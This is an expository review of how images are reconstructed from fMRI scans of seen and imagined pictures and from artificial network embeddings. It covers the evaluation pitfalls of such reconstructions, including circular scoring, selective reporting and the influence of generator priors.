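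**Selective reporting.** The main figures in the original study show reconstructions from only one of the three participants. Reconstructions from the other two are in the supplement, and Shirakawa and colleagues judged them noticeably worse. When they used the released code to reconstruct target pictures that the paper had not shown, the results also looked worse, even for the featured participant. Repeated runs on the same scan gave visibly different pictures, which did not consistently match the quality of the published examples.

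Shirakawa and colleagues suspect that the published examples were the best of several runs, but they can't confirm this because the released code doesn't fix its random seed, so nobody can reproduce the exact runs behind the figures. Readers can check the choice of participant more easily, by comparing the main figures with the supplement.

Koide-Majima and colleagues scored their reconstructions with the same features that the search had tried to match, which makes the scores circular. To show the effect of this circularity, Shirakawa and colleagues ran the search with only the decoded CLIP features and left out the VGG19 features, which carry most of the visual detail. The resulting pictures looked very different from the targets. They were still matched to the correct target in about 75% of pairwise comparisons in CLIP space, but in little more than chance by pixel correlation.

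The test compares each reconstruction with the features of the true target, so a scan with no information would score about 50%, even in CLIP space. The 75% score therefore means that the decoded CLIP features reflect something about what people imagined. But the translator extracted that information before the search drew anything, and the search is designed to make the picture match the decoded features. The score mostly measures how well the translator works, and is weak evidence that the picture looks like the target.

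The test used ten natural pictures. If each shows a different kind of thing, a system that recovers only the category could win every comparison.

The low pixel score is weaker evidence against Koide-Majima and colleagues' reconstructions than it seems. People imagining a picture may get its position, colour or brightness wrong, and any of these errors lowers pixel correlation. Shen and colleagues' reconstructions of imagined shapes scored only 51.9% by pixel correlation, but human raters matched them to the right shapes 83.2% of the time. Human raters might also have matched some of Koide-Majima and colleagues' pictures correctly.

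Shirakawa and colleagues tested whether the two additions helped by running the method with both, with each alone, and with neither. For each target, they recorded which of the four reconstructions came closest on measures that the search had not optimised, including DreamSim and AlexNet features. No version was consistently best, and the full method had at most a slight advantage when compared directly with the version that had neither addition.

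This comparison is the most useful part of the reanalysis because it changes one thing at a time. It shows that CLIP features and noisy sampling contributed little. It doesn't show that the method is no better than iCNN, because the version with neither addition still used Koide-Majima and colleagues' image generator and loss function, which differ from those in the 2019 method and may have helped. Picking the closest of four pictures also doesn't show whether any of them was good.

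The search runs for 1,000 ordinary steps before the 500 noisy sampling steps, and the noise is tiny. Shirakawa and colleagues compared the pictures before and after the noisy steps and found an average difference of 4.89 on a scale of 0 to 255, or about 2%. Larger steps or more noise didn't improve the pictures and often damaged their structure. They also point out that a working sampler would produce many plausible pictures, and the differences between them would show which details the scan doesn't determine, but the published method keeps only the last picture.

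### The original authors' answers

Koide-Majima and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the reanalysis, but they address several of the same points in their answers to readers on the study's website, *FAQ (English)*.

They say that, for fairness, they scored each method with the similarity measure it was based on. This avoids marking a method down for ignoring features it was never meant to match, but it also means that the two headline figures, 75.3% and 50.3%, come from different tests. Imagined pictures may be easier to identify by CLIP features than by VGG19 features, whichever method reconstructs them. Scoring both methods in both feature spaces, and in a third that neither uses, would show whether the gap comes from the methods or the measures.

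They answer that human ratings depend on who does the rating, since attentive people will score well and infants who can't follow the instructions will score at chance. They had prepared a human evaluation but left it out because none of the paper's five reviewers asked for it. Differences between raters are a better reason to recruit many of them and report how well they agree than to skip human evaluation, especially for imagined pictures, where the automatic measures disagree so much.

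Koide-Majima and colleagues also say that they reproduced the older method with the official code and decoded features from Kamitani's laboratory. Shirakawa and colleagues call this comparison ambiguous and contrast its low scores with the 2019 study by Shen and colleagues, in which human raters were right more than 80% of the time on imagined pictures. That contrast is unfair to Koide-Majima and colleagues, because the figure above 80% was for simple shapes, which they excluded from their test, and Shen and colleagues had reported that imagined natural pictures were not reconstructed well.

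The page cites an experiment in the original paper as evidence that Bayesian estimation works in the sampling step. According to Shirakawa and colleagues, that experiment tested the effect of the image generator without removing the sampling. The page does not address this objection or the finding that the pictures barely change during sampling.

The institutions behind the study had already moderated their claims three weeks after the announcement. In QST's *令和５年 11 月 30 日実施プレスリリース「心に描いた風景を脳信号から復元！」の補足説明* (2023), a supplement to the press release, they acknowledge that the reconstructions capture only features of the imagined pictures and can't be called lookalikes. They also explain that the accuracy figure comes from a two-choice test scored by AI, and that researchers disagree about which evaluation method is best.

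### How much a success should count

Kamitani and Shirakawa use a likelihood ratio to compare tests of this kind. By Bayes' rule,

odds after = odds before × Pr(convincing | true) / Pr(convincing | false)

Here "true" means that the reconstruction carries information from the person's brain activity beyond what the prior or the category supplies. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, a convincing result is not evidence either way.

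Suppose first that "convincing" means "looks realistic". Kamitani and Shirakawa assume that 95% of genuine reconstructions and 90% of spurious ones look realistic. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. A reader who gave a reconstruction a 10% chance of being genuine should raise that to about 10.5% if it looks realistic.

Now suppose that "convincing" means picking the right picture out of 100 candidates. If a genuine reconstruction succeeds 90% of the time and a spurious one 1% of the time, success is 90 times as likely for a genuine one. After seeing a success, the same reader should raise their probability that the reconstruction is genuine from 10% to about 91%.

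Kamitani and Shirakawa's four probabilities are illustrative; they did not measure any of them. They acknowledge that they are parties to the dispute and that the example comes from their own earlier work. The 90% is optimistic by current standards. In *Mind captioning*, a study that turns brain activity into written descriptions, the best participants' descriptions identified which of 100 videos they were recalling nearly 40% of the time.

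The 1% assumes that a spurious reconstruction does no better than guessing, which depends on how researchers choose the candidates. If the candidates come at random from 40 categories, a system that recovers only the category succeeds 37% of the time. The ratio then falls from 90 to about 2.4, and the reader's 10% rises only to 21%. If all 100 candidates come from the same category, knowing the category doesn't help, and the ratio returns to 90. Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend same-category candidates for this reason.

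By this ratio, a single win in a pairwise test is weak evidence. Pure guessing wins half of these tests, so one win can at most double the odds. Against a system that recovers only the image's category, out of 40, a win is almost no evidence, because the ratio is at most 1/0.9875, or about 1.01. Many wins provide more evidence, but not in proportion to their number, because results from one system share training data and shortcuts.

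Genuine reconstructions also fail harder tests more often. Even so, MindEye2's score of 23.8% with 1,000 candidates gives a likelihood ratio of about 240 against pure guessing and about 6 against a system that recovers only the cluster. A likelihood ratio should therefore always be reported with the alternative it was calculated against.

Kamitani and Shirakawa also try to explain why realistic pictures impress people so much. A viewer who sees a detailed match may feel that the system picked one picture out of an enormous number, N. But if the system really draws only a small number of types, k, then a picture that has nothing to do with the scan will look right about one time in k. They call the difference "phantom evidence":

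phantom evidence = log(N/k)

In Kamitani and Shirakawa's example, the viewer can imagine a million pictures (N) but the system can draw only 50 types (k), so the viewer overestimates the strength of the evidence by a factor of 20,000. Higher resolution widens the gap, because it increases N without increasing k. The idea explains the illusion well but is hard to use as a measurement, since N depends on what the viewer has in mind. Kamitani and Shirakawa accept that the value only has meaning relative to a stated baseline. They also note that they chose the lowest of three possible counts of k, which gives the largest gap.

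### Choosing a set of tests

The most important change is to draw the comparison pictures from the target's own category. If the clusters in NSD's 982 usual test photographs were equal in size, each would provide about 25 candidates, and a system that recovered only the cluster would succeed about 4% of the time, the same as guessing. The candidates should also be similar in brightness and layout, since a system could otherwise succeed by recovering that the picture was mostly blue. Kamitani and Shirakawa add that the strictest version uses categories that were absent from training. Deeprecon's 50 test photographs come from new categories, but they can't be used for this test because each category has only one photograph. Researchers would need to scan people looking at several photographs from each new category.

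The second requirement is that the feature space used for scoring played no part in making the picture. CLIP doesn't meet this requirement for most diffusion systems, and VGG19 doesn't for iCNN, because those systems use them in reconstruction. Other networks may be only partly independent, since many image networks learned from the same photographs and represent them in similar ways. It helps to use several different networks and to score every system in the same feature spaces.

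Human judges are the best check on whether a picture looks like its target to a person. They should choose between candidate images from the same category, without knowing which system produced the reconstruction. Researchers can also show judges only the reconstruction and ask about the original, such as which way the animal faces, how many people there are, or what colour the car is. They can then compare the answers with what people would guess from the category alone. For a picture of a tennis player, a judge would get credit for correctly answering "left-handed" but not "holding a racket", which people could guess from the category.

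Finally, researchers should publish every reconstruction for every participant, with a fixed number of runs per scan. Scotti and colleagues did much of this for MindEye by posting online all 982 test reconstructions for each of the four participants. If a paper has room for only a few, choosing them at random from all participants gives readers a fair impression. Readers who doubt a score can check the full set, for example by counting how many zebras face the right way.

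## Judge reconstructions of imagined pictures

Imagining a picture produces brain activity that only partly resembles the activity from seeing it. Kneeland, Scotti and colleagues (2025) note in *NSD-Imagery* that, according to earlier research, the signal from imagining is much weaker relative to the noise, varies in fewer independent ways, and represents the picture more coarsely in early visual areas.

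Imagery scans are also scarce because participants usually have to memorise pictures before the session. Most researchers therefore fit the translator on scans of people looking at photographs, then apply it to scans of people imagining pictures. A linear translator turns a weak response into features close to the training average. If researchers first rescale the scans to a standard spread, as Kneeland and colleagues did, the features become noisier instead. Either way, the features specify less of the picture and the generator fills in more.

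Content carries over from seeing to imagining better than layout does. *Seeing Without Seeing*, the November 2026 review by Zhang, Liang and Zhou, describes a 2010 experiment in which classifiers sorted brain activity into four object categories. Classifiers trained on seeing and tested on imagining, or the reverse, were right about half the time, as often as classifiers trained and tested on imagining. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. But in the early visual areas that map the visual field, only classifiers trained and tested on seeing beat chance.

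### Scoring without the original

Nobody can put an imagined surfer next to the reconstruction and compare them. Researchers use a stand-in for the truth, such as the photograph the person memorised or the description they heard. For any measure of distance d, *Seeing Without Seeing* gives a limit on how far this can mislead:

|d(reconstruction, stand-in) − d(reconstruction, imagined picture)| ≤ d(stand-in, imagined picture)

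If the reconstruction is 5 units from the stand-in and the imagined picture is 3 units from the stand-in, the reconstruction is between 2 and 8 units from the imagined picture. In practice, nobody knows how far the imagined picture is from the stand-in. These bounds also don't apply in general to pairwise identification, CLIP similarity or human ratings, the scores that imagery studies mostly use.

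Collecting more data does not remove this error. If someone memorised a photograph of a surfer riding left but imagines him riding right, an accurate reconstruction of the imagined picture loses points. A system that got only "surfing" from the scan would sometimes draw him riding left and gain points. People also differ in how vividly and accurately they imagine, so a method can look better because of the participants it was tested on.

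The review separates pictures that people recall from pictures that they make up. Some of the studies it covers scored reconstructions of imagined pictures against an image, and in all of these the participants were recalling something they had seen before the session. It is therefore an open question whether these methods work on newly invented pictures. The review suggests cueing people with new combinations, such as a red circle above a blue square, so that researchers can draw the target without showing it to participants. After each trial, participants could also draw what they had imagined.

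### Eighteen things to imagine

For NSD-Imagery, all eight NSD participants returned for another session. They had memorised 18 items, each paired with a letter:

- six simple shapes (four bars at different angles and two crosses)
- six complex pictures (five photographs from NSD's shared set and one painting)
- six concepts, given as single words such as "banana" and "stripes"

In the imagery trials, participants saw only the letter, for three seconds, and imagined the item inside a frame on the screen. In other trials they saw the pictures.

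Kneeland and colleagues tested iCNN, Brain-Diffuser, MindEye, MindEye2 and the 2023 version of Takagi and Nishimoto's system. They trained each only on brain activity recorded while people looked at NSD photographs, using data from the four participants who had completed the original experiment. The team includes Kay and Naselaris, who helped make NSD, and Scotti, who led the work on both MindEye systems.

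For each target, about 500 online raters chose between two reconstructions from the same system and participant, one made from the scan for that target and one from the scan for a different item of the same type. Takagi and Nishimoto's system did not beat chance even on seen pictures, so its failure on imagined ones is weak evidence about imagery.

*Seeing Without Seeing* compares the other four systems with MIRAGE, which Kneeland and some of the same colleagues later designed for mental imagery. All five systems were less accurate for imagined pictures than for seen ones, by 5.9 to 26.1 percentage points, and their ranking changed. The reviewers caution that they combined published values from two papers rather than running one controlled experiment.

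The published averages also cover different items, because the imagined average includes the six words, which have no seen version. The last two columns below leave the words out.

| System | Seen | Imagined, all items | Drop | Imagined, without words | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 84.2% | 78.3% | 5.9 | 78.6% | 5.7 |
| Brain-Diffuser | 80.1% | 74.0% | 6.2 | 75.5% | 4.7 |
| iCNN | 74.5% | 66.2% | 8.4 | 68.4% | 6.1 |
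| MindEye | 84.3% | 73.0% | 11.3 | 76.6% | 7.7 |
| MindEye2 | 83.1% | 57.0% | 26.1 | 57.5% | 25.5 |

Four of the five systems score 4.7 to 7.7 points lower when participants imagine the 12 pictures than when they see them. These four keep almost the same order, except that MIRAGE and MindEye, which were practically tied on seen pictures, swap places. The change in ranking comes mainly from MindEye2, which is close to the best on seen pictures and far behind on imagined ones. All the drops would probably be larger if the same number of repetitions were averaged for both conditions, because participants imagined each picture 16 times but saw it only eight times.

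Layout accuracy fell more than these ratings suggest. MIRAGE kept 83% of its above-chance score with human raters but only 47% of its pixel correlation, which fell from 0.221 to 0.104.

### Which decoders transferred best

Kneeland and colleagues conclude that simple linear translators and a combination of image and text features, both used in Brain-Diffuser, transfer best. They suspect that MindEye2's very large image embedding breaks down when the signal is weak. This is plausible, but a comparison of five systems that differ in many ways can't establish it. The version of iCNN they tested also had a linear translator, ridge regression in place of its own, yet it did worse than MindEye, which uses a deep network.

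MIRAGE provides better evidence because Kneeland changed its parts one at a time. Besides the benefit of ridge regression described earlier, an image embedding of 768 numbers worked better than MindEye2's, which has more than 400,000, and text and image features together beat either alone. However, these comparisons use automated scores, which the paper calls volatile on so few pictures. The team also designed MIRAGE after seeing how other systems did on NSD-Imagery, then tested it on the same 18 items, so some of its lead may not carry over to new items.

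In *Seeing the imagined*, Spera, Boccato and colleagues (2026) adapted a decoder instead. They kept a system trained on seen pictures fixed and trained a small network to convert imagery scans into input it could use. Scores for content improved in all four people. But the small network was trained on imagery scans of the same complex pictures used for scoring, and each picture had its own letter on the screen. The network could have learned to recognise those few pictures, or even the letters, without getting better at decoding imagined pictures in general. Leaving one picture out of training at a time would test this.

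The letters are a smaller concern for the systems in the table. Those systems were not trained on letters paired with pictures, so they could not have learned which picture a letter stood for.

### How much came from the scan

MIRAGE, Brain-Diffuser and MindEye all scored between 82% and 84% on imagined complex pictures. These pictures include doughnuts, a surfer and an animal with a beak, so a system that recovered only each picture's subject could win most of the comparisons. The scores show that the scans contained information about what people were imagining, but not that the reconstructions have the right details.

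The bars and crosses are a better test. A generator trained on photographs should have little bias toward a diagonal bar over a vertical one, so the difference has to come from the scan. Raters matched MIRAGE's reconstructions of imagined shapes correctly 73.9% of the time and MindEye's 71.0%, so the reconstructions do preserve some structure. MindEye2 scored 50.2%, no better than guessing, although it scored 75.5% when people saw the same shapes.

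Kneeland also varied how strongly the diffusion model could alter MIRAGE's rough picture. With almost no diffusion, the reconstructions remained highly identifiable, and stronger diffusion mainly made them look better. That is good evidence that the diffusion model's prior isn't what makes MIRAGE's outputs identifiable.

The pictures printed in the two papers make the reconstructions look better than the ratings do. The main comparison figures show the best of ten reconstructions for each item, chosen by how well they score against the target. Choosing one of ten can add up to log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of information about the target, more than the 2.6 bits needed to tell six pictures apart. Selection was also a concern in the reanalysis of Koide-Majima and colleagues' imagined pictures. However, both papers here state the selection rule and publish median and worst cases, and the ratings draw on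 all ten reconstructions.

### Imagining from a spoken description

The dataset in *AVID*, released in November 2026, uses no memorised pictures. Nine young adults, chosen because they reported fairly vivid imagery, lay in a 5-tesla scanner with their eyes closed, listened to short descriptions in Mandarin and imagined each one as a still scene. They heard 800 descriptions of everyday scenes, such as a man snowboarding, twice each. Seven also heard 400 descriptions of simple items, such as a blue diamond on the left.

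Imagining a scene from a description involves more invention than recalling a memorised picture. The descriptions came from captions of COCO photographs, which stand in for the imagined pictures, but participants did not see the photographs during the task. A perfect reconstruction of what someone imagined could therefore look quite unlike the photograph.

The team had about 67 hours of recordings, enough to train existing systems on imagery itself. MindEye did best on most measures for scenes, scoring 65.9% in pairwise identification using CLIP image features. To check how much the results depended on the scans, the researchers shuffled the pairings of scans and descriptions 50 times for each participant, without changing the trained system.

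| Measure, MindEye on scenes | Real scans | Shuffled scans |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, CLIP image features | 65.9% | 50.0% |
| Pairwise, match to the description (SigLIP) | 70.6% | 50.0% |
| Pixel correlation | 0.056 | 0.027 |
| SSIM | 0.291 | 0.283 |

The real scans did better than all 50 shuffles on every measure, so MindEye's output depends on the scan. But the wrong scans still produced about half of the pixel correlation and 97% of the SSIM, which would give SSIM a neural dependence score of 0.03 if chance counts as zero. The shuffle mixes scenes of all kinds, so it can't show whether the output reflects anything from the scan beyond the type of scene.

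A second control used a system that turns the scans into captions. On ROUGE-L, a measure of overlapping word sequences, captions from real scans scored 0.252, compared with 0.230 for Gaussian noise and 0.227 for shuffled scans. The advantage was consistent across participants, but the system could get about nine-tenths of the score without any information from the right scan.

The researchers also decoded colour and position directly, without an image generator. For the simple items, they identified the position correctly 44.0% of the time, against 20% for guessing, and the colour 39.5% of the time, against 33.3%. When they replaced the scans with Gaussian noise, accuracy was at chance. These results are the cleanest evidence that the scans contain information about specific attributes.

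Much of that information was missing from the reconstructions. A vision-language model found the right object, letter or shape in at most 3.4% of the reconstructions of simple items, against about 1% for guessing. Accuracy was this low even though the split was easy, with 66 of the 80 test items showing an object, letter or shape that was also in the training set. MindEye's reconstructions of these items had an SSIM of 0.96 but a pixel correlation slightly below zero, probably because the reconstructions and their targets were both mostly blank background.

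A participant who hears "on the left" also understands the words, so a system could decode the sentence rather than a mental image. The researchers excluded data from brain areas that responded to speech or language in a separate test, and MindEye's score on scenes hardly changed, at 65.7%. That makes a purely auditory explanation unlikely. But other areas can also represent what a sentence means, and early visual cortex supplied only about 5% of the data. Scanning people as they heard the same descriptions without trying to imagine them would help separate understanding from imagery.

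### What such a picture can support

A reader who sees a picture labelled as someone's imagination should first find out who chose what the person imagined. In NSD-Imagery, the researchers chose it, the participants cooperated, and each reconstruction came from 16 repetitions. If MIRAGE produces a surfer under those conditions, that is moderate evidence that the person was imagining the surfer and not the doughnuts, but weak evidence about the wave or the surfer's face. Raters choosing between only two reconstructions picked the wrong one more than a fifth of the time.

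These results support a limited claim about mental privacy: fMRI can reveal something about which of a few known items a willing person is imagining. They do not show that fMRI can recover an unknown mental picture from a single scan or from a person who resists. *Seeing Without Seeing* advises against using such reconstructions as evidence of memory or intent, and the terms of *AVID* exclude claims about private mental content beyond its task.

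Decoders that need less data from each person also need less of that person's cooperation. The review points out that people who agreed to have their responses to photographs recorded did not necessarily agree to have those recordings used to decode imagination. It also describes people with aphantasia, who report no mental images but whose visual cortex still contains decodable information about what they try to imagine. A decoder might therefore one day reveal content that a person sincerely denies having pictured.

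Inaccurate pictures can do harm too. If a generator adds a weapon to a reconstruction of someone's memory, that person has no original picture to show that the weapon wasn't in the memory. When a patient can't respond, doctors could mistake a detailed picture for a sign of awareness even though it came mostly from the prior. They could also conclude from a failed reconstruction that a conscious patient is unaware.

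## How images are decoded from artificial network embeddings

Brain decoding uses an embedding as an intermediate step between the scan and the picture. Researchers who study artificial networks instead reconstruct pictures to understand the embedding itself. They run a photograph I through a trained encoder network E, whose weights they keep fixed ("frozen"). A separately trained decoder G, which does the job of the generator in a brain-decoding system, turns the embedding back into a picture. Similarities between the picture and the photograph suggest what information the encoder kept.

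This is the recovery check, G(E(I)). Here it is the whole experiment, because there is no scan and no translator.

### From searching to averaging

*Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014) reconstructs a photograph from its embedding without a decoder network. Like the later iCNN, it searches for an image whose features match a target, in this case the photograph's embedding. The search penalises extreme pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

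Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed 100 photographs from their activations at every layer of a version of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. Reconstructions from the convolutional layers, which come first, resembled the photograph but grew fuzzier with depth. Reconstructions from the last layers had the right parts in the wrong places, so a flamingo became several of different sizes.

The last layer had the lowest matching error, 8.5%, although the images reconstructed from it had lost most of the photograph's detail. When Mahendran and Vedaldi made the penalty a hundred times weaker, the error fell to 5.3%. They report that images made with a much weaker penalty barely resemble natural ones. An image can therefore match an embedding closely but look nothing like the photograph, and even in this simple method the prior strongly affects how the image looks.

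Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a decoder network f instead. Training minimised the average squared error ‖x − f(φ)‖² between each photograph x and the picture decoded from its embedding φ. The best possible answer to that problem is

f(φ₀) = E[x | φ = φ₀]

which is the average of all the natural images that could have produced the embedding φ₀, weighted by how likely each one is. If an embedding fits a dog facing left and a dog facing right equally well, the output is a blur of both. So the amount of blur indicates how much the embedding leaves open.

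These blurry pictures preserved colour and the rough position of objects even when the decoder received only AlexNet's final class scores. Mahendran and Vedaldi's search had recovered neither from the higher layers, although the information was present there.

Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained the encoder along with the decoder, which produced much better images from the higher layers. They treat the difference between the two results as an estimate of how much image information AlexNet loses because it was trained to classify images rather than reconstruct them.

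Their follow-up, *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016), attributes the over-smoothed results to the averaging. It adds a second network that penalises unrealistic output, which makes the pictures sharper. But the blur is then no longer available as a clue, and the decoder returns only one picture per embedding, so there are no others to compare it with.

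### Drawing many pictures from one embedding

A diffusion model conditioned on an embedding can produce sharp pictures and still show which details the embedding doesn't specify, because each draw of starting noise gives a different picture. Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021) built such a decoder, the representation-conditioned diffusion model (RCDM), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*.

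Its training follows the usual diffusion recipe, except that the denoiser also receives the frozen embedding h = E(x). With ε as the noise added to a photograph x, and xₜ as the noisy picture at step t, training minimises

‖ε_θ(xₜ, t, h) − ε‖²

In most experiments, h contains 2,048 numbers. A linear layer reduces them to 512, which then adjust the normalisation layers throughout the denoiser. Bordes and colleagues used no class labels and trained a separate RCDM for each kind of embedding.

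Researchers examine a photograph's embedding by generating several pictures from it, each from different noise. They interpret details that stay the same across the pictures as encoded in the embedding, and details that vary as filled in by the decoder. Later users have adopted this rule unchanged. *Missing Target-Relevant Information Prediction with World Model* (2025), a study of image search, trained its RCDM decoders for 350,000 iterations and states both parts of the rule without qualification.

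Bordes and colleagues ran the generated pictures back through the encoder and ranked 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs by how close their embeddings were to that of each generated picture. With DINO, an encoder trained without labels, the original photograph had an average rank of 1.00, so it was almost always the closest. This is good evidence that the samples differed mostly in ways that hardly change the embedding. The evidence is weaker for a network trained with labels, where the average rank was 5.65. Even the closest of 50,000 photographs can have a different embedding from the generated picture, so the encoder may still respond to some of the differences between samples.

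This check doesn't test the first half of the rule, because a picture can map back to the right embedding whether its constant details came from the embedding or from the prior.

### Backbone and projector

RCDM's best-known result concerns self-supervised networks, which learn from pictures without labels. Bordes and colleagues studied a type that learns to give similar embeddings to altered versions of the same photograph, such as crops or recoloured copies. During training, the network consists of a backbone, which does most of the processing, and a small network on top, the projector, which produces the embeddings being compared. Users normally discard the projector after training and keep the backbone.

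RCDM's samples suggest that the backbone's embeddings still reflect the alterations. Many researchers had assumed that the backbone ignores them, since training rewards the whole network for doing so. Pictures generated from one backbone embedding varied little, and even the animal's pose and size stayed the same, while pictures generated from a projector embedding varied much more. Simple classifiers were also more accurate on ImageNet with backbone embeddings (69% to 75%, depending on the network) than with projector embeddings (61% to 65%).

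Both decoders were trained on the same photographs, so they should have learned similar priors. The extra variation with the projector is therefore hard to attribute to the prior, which makes comparing two embeddings safer than interpreting one alone.

Bordes and colleagues then removed the photograph's colour, zoomed in or out, or shifted it vertically, and decoded the new embedding each time. With backbone embeddings from DINO and from SimCLR, another self-supervised method, the samples reflected the changes in colour and scale but not the vertical shift. The projector embeddings kept little information about whether the photograph was grey or what colour its background was, though DINO's did preserve scale. The exception was Barlow Twins, whose 8,192-number projector embedding gave samples much like its backbone's.

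This experiment is stronger evidence than constancy because the same decoder, with the same prior, produced coloured images from one embedding and grey images from another.

### When a constant detail comes from the prior

Dosovitskiy and Brox had already encountered the weakness in the first half of the rule. Some of the features they decoded were simple edge and texture descriptors computed from greyscale versions of the photographs. Their decoder still produced colour pictures, and it often got the colours of grass, trees, sea and sky right. It left some areas, such as people, grey and sometimes produced the wrong colour.

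Dosovitskiy and Brox explain that the decoder identified the content and applied the prior it had learned in training. The features carried some information about colour, since anything with the texture of grass is probably green, but they could not be used to distinguish a green lawn from the same lawn painted blue. A diffusion decoder trained on these features would probably produce a green lawn in every sample, and a reader following RCDM's rule would conclude that the features encoded the lawn's colour.

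The rule goes wrong because it measures only half of what matters. For a detail a, such as colour, the information that the embedding z adds is

H(a) − H(a | z)

where H(a) is how uncertain the detail is before anyone looks at the embedding, and H(a | z) is how uncertain it remains afterwards. Sampling estimates the second term. If the first is also close to zero, constancy is no evidence that the embedding recorded anything.

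If 99% of the bananas in the decoder's training pictures are yellow, and an embedding records "banana" but nothing about colour, ten samples will all be yellow with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Ten yellow bananas are therefore almost no evidence that the embedding records colour. If airliners face left in half of those pictures, and an embedding records "airliner" but not its direction, ten samples will all face the same way only about 0.2% of the time, so ten matching airliners are good evidence that the embedding records direction.

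The first term depends on everything else in the picture. Grass may be green in 95% of all photographs but nearly always brown in photographs of deserts. A reader would need to know how often the detail occurs in pictures whose other content is the same, and for most details nobody can look that up.

A narrow training set makes this worse. In *Do You Remember?*, Yu, Zheng and Yu (2026) trained a diffusion decoder on the internal activity of a language model that had processed pictures of faces. The decoder produced blurred facial outlines that looked like traces of the originals. They report that, in a later comparison, the decoder drew clear faces from the image codes that enter the language model but only noise from the activity inside it. They now suggest that the outlines came from the decoder's prior.

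Yu and colleagues conclude that the activity contains almost no recoverable visual information. This conclusion is too strong, because a decoder can fail even when the information is there.

Bordes and colleagues demonstrated this with segmentation masks from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. The masks mark the road, cars and other objects in flat colours. An RCDM trained on ImageNet reproduced the masks badly from DINO's embeddings. The team then trained a new RCDM on Cityscapes masks and kept the same encoder, which had learned only from ImageNet. The new decoder reproduced the masks almost exactly. Its prior must have helped, since streets have similar layouts, but the embedding must also have contained much more about each mask than the first decoder's pictures showed. So the second half of the rule can fail too, when the decoder has not learned to use what the embedding contains.

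### What the newer decoders recover

Since 2025, much of the work on decoding images from frozen encoders' embeddings has come from people who build image generators and want to use the embeddings as latent features. They need good pictures, so they have greatly improved the decoders. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) reports that decoders for frozen encoders match or beat Stable Diffusion's autoencoder on reconstruction FID.

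Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two sets of images by the statistics of their features in an image-recognition network. A low FID means that the reconstructions as a group resemble the originals as a group. FID does not compare each reconstruction with its own original, so a decoder could score well while changing details in every image.

*Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details* (Drexlin, Hense and Dippel, 2026) gives the clearest recent figures on this. It decodes images from DINOv2 and DINOv3, two successors of DINO, with a network that produces each image in a single pass instead of by diffusion. Both encoders output a vector for each patch of the image and four extra vectors, called registers, that belong to no particular patch. The last column below shows PSNR, which measures pixel agreement with the original; higher is better.

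| Encoder | Decoder input | Reconstruction FID | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Patches | 0.521 | 19.5 dB |
| DINOv2 | Patches and registers | 0.472 | 19.7 dB |
| DINOv3 | Patches | 0.467 | 20.3 dB |
| DINOv3 | Patches and registers | 0.442 | 20.5 dB |

The FID values are very low, but a PSNR of 20 dB means a typical pixel error of a tenth of the full range, or about 25 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. The pictures are realistic and close to the originals, but not copies. When Drexlin and colleagues decoded the four registers alone, they recovered some colour and texture but lost many objects and most of the layout.

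They also kept the patches the same but took the registers from a recoloured version of the photograph. The average colour of the output shifted in the same direction, about half as far as the recolouring itself would have shifted it. The decoder and its prior stayed the same, as with RCDM's grey photographs, so the registers must have influenced the colour.

How much of an image a decoder can recover also depends on which part of the encoder supplies the embedding. Vision transformers such as DINOv2 produce a class token, a single vector summarising the whole image. *Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) searched for an image that matched DINOv2's class token and recovered a dog's texture but not its pose or position. Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* that adding up the outputs of an encoder's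 last several layers gives much better reconstructions than using the final layer alone. Details missing from the final layer may therefore still be present in earlier ones.

A vector as small as the class token can evidently support a good reconstruction, but ordinary training doesn't require the encoder to put the necessary details there. *Adapting Self-Supervised Representations as a Latent Space for Efficient Generation* (Gui, Schusterbauer et al., 2025) decodes a single token, typically of 768 numbers, with flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. Reconstruction was poor when the token was frozen. When training adjusted the encoder's class-token input and kept the encoder's other weights fixed, the pictures were close to the originals, with a reconstruction FID of 1.85. But those pictures no longer show what the original network kept, because the encoder was changed.

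*Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) compares two encoders of the same design, SigLIP and SigLIP2. SigLIP was trained only to match images with text, while SigLIP2 was also trained on other tasks, such as filling in hidden parts of images. A decoder trained on 115,000 COCO photographs reconstructed images better from SigLIP2 at all four resolutions tested. The extra tasks may not explain the whole difference, because the encoders were trained on different subsets of one data source. The smallest version of either encoder turns an image of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values into 14 × 14 × 768 = 150,528 features, so any information lost at that size is lost because of what the encoder computes, not because it outputs too few numbers.

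Some diffusion decoders receive information that bypasses the embedding. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, use such a decoder to find out what a classifier relies on. They shift a photograph's embedding in one direction, decode it and check whether the new picture changes the classifier's decision. They found that a classifier of railway cars relied partly on a view down a receding track. To keep the rest of the photograph unchanged, they first compute a starting code from which the decoder would reproduce the original photograph, then reuse that code with the shifted embedding. The method is suited to testing what an edit does. But because the code can carry details that the embedding lacks, an accurate background in the new picture doesn't show that the embedding recorded the background.

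### How the setting differs from the brain

| | Brain | Artificial network |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Responses to the same picture differ between showings | A frozen encoder gives the same embedding every time |
| Training pairs | Usually some thousands of pictures per person | As many as computing allows, such as ImageNet's 1.2 million |
| Access to the encoder | Researchers measure part of its activity, indirectly | Researchers can read every layer and run any new picture |
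| True embedding | Unknown; the translator predicts another network's features | Known exactly |
| Shared training data | The brain did not learn from the generator's pictures | Encoder and decoder often learned from the same collection |

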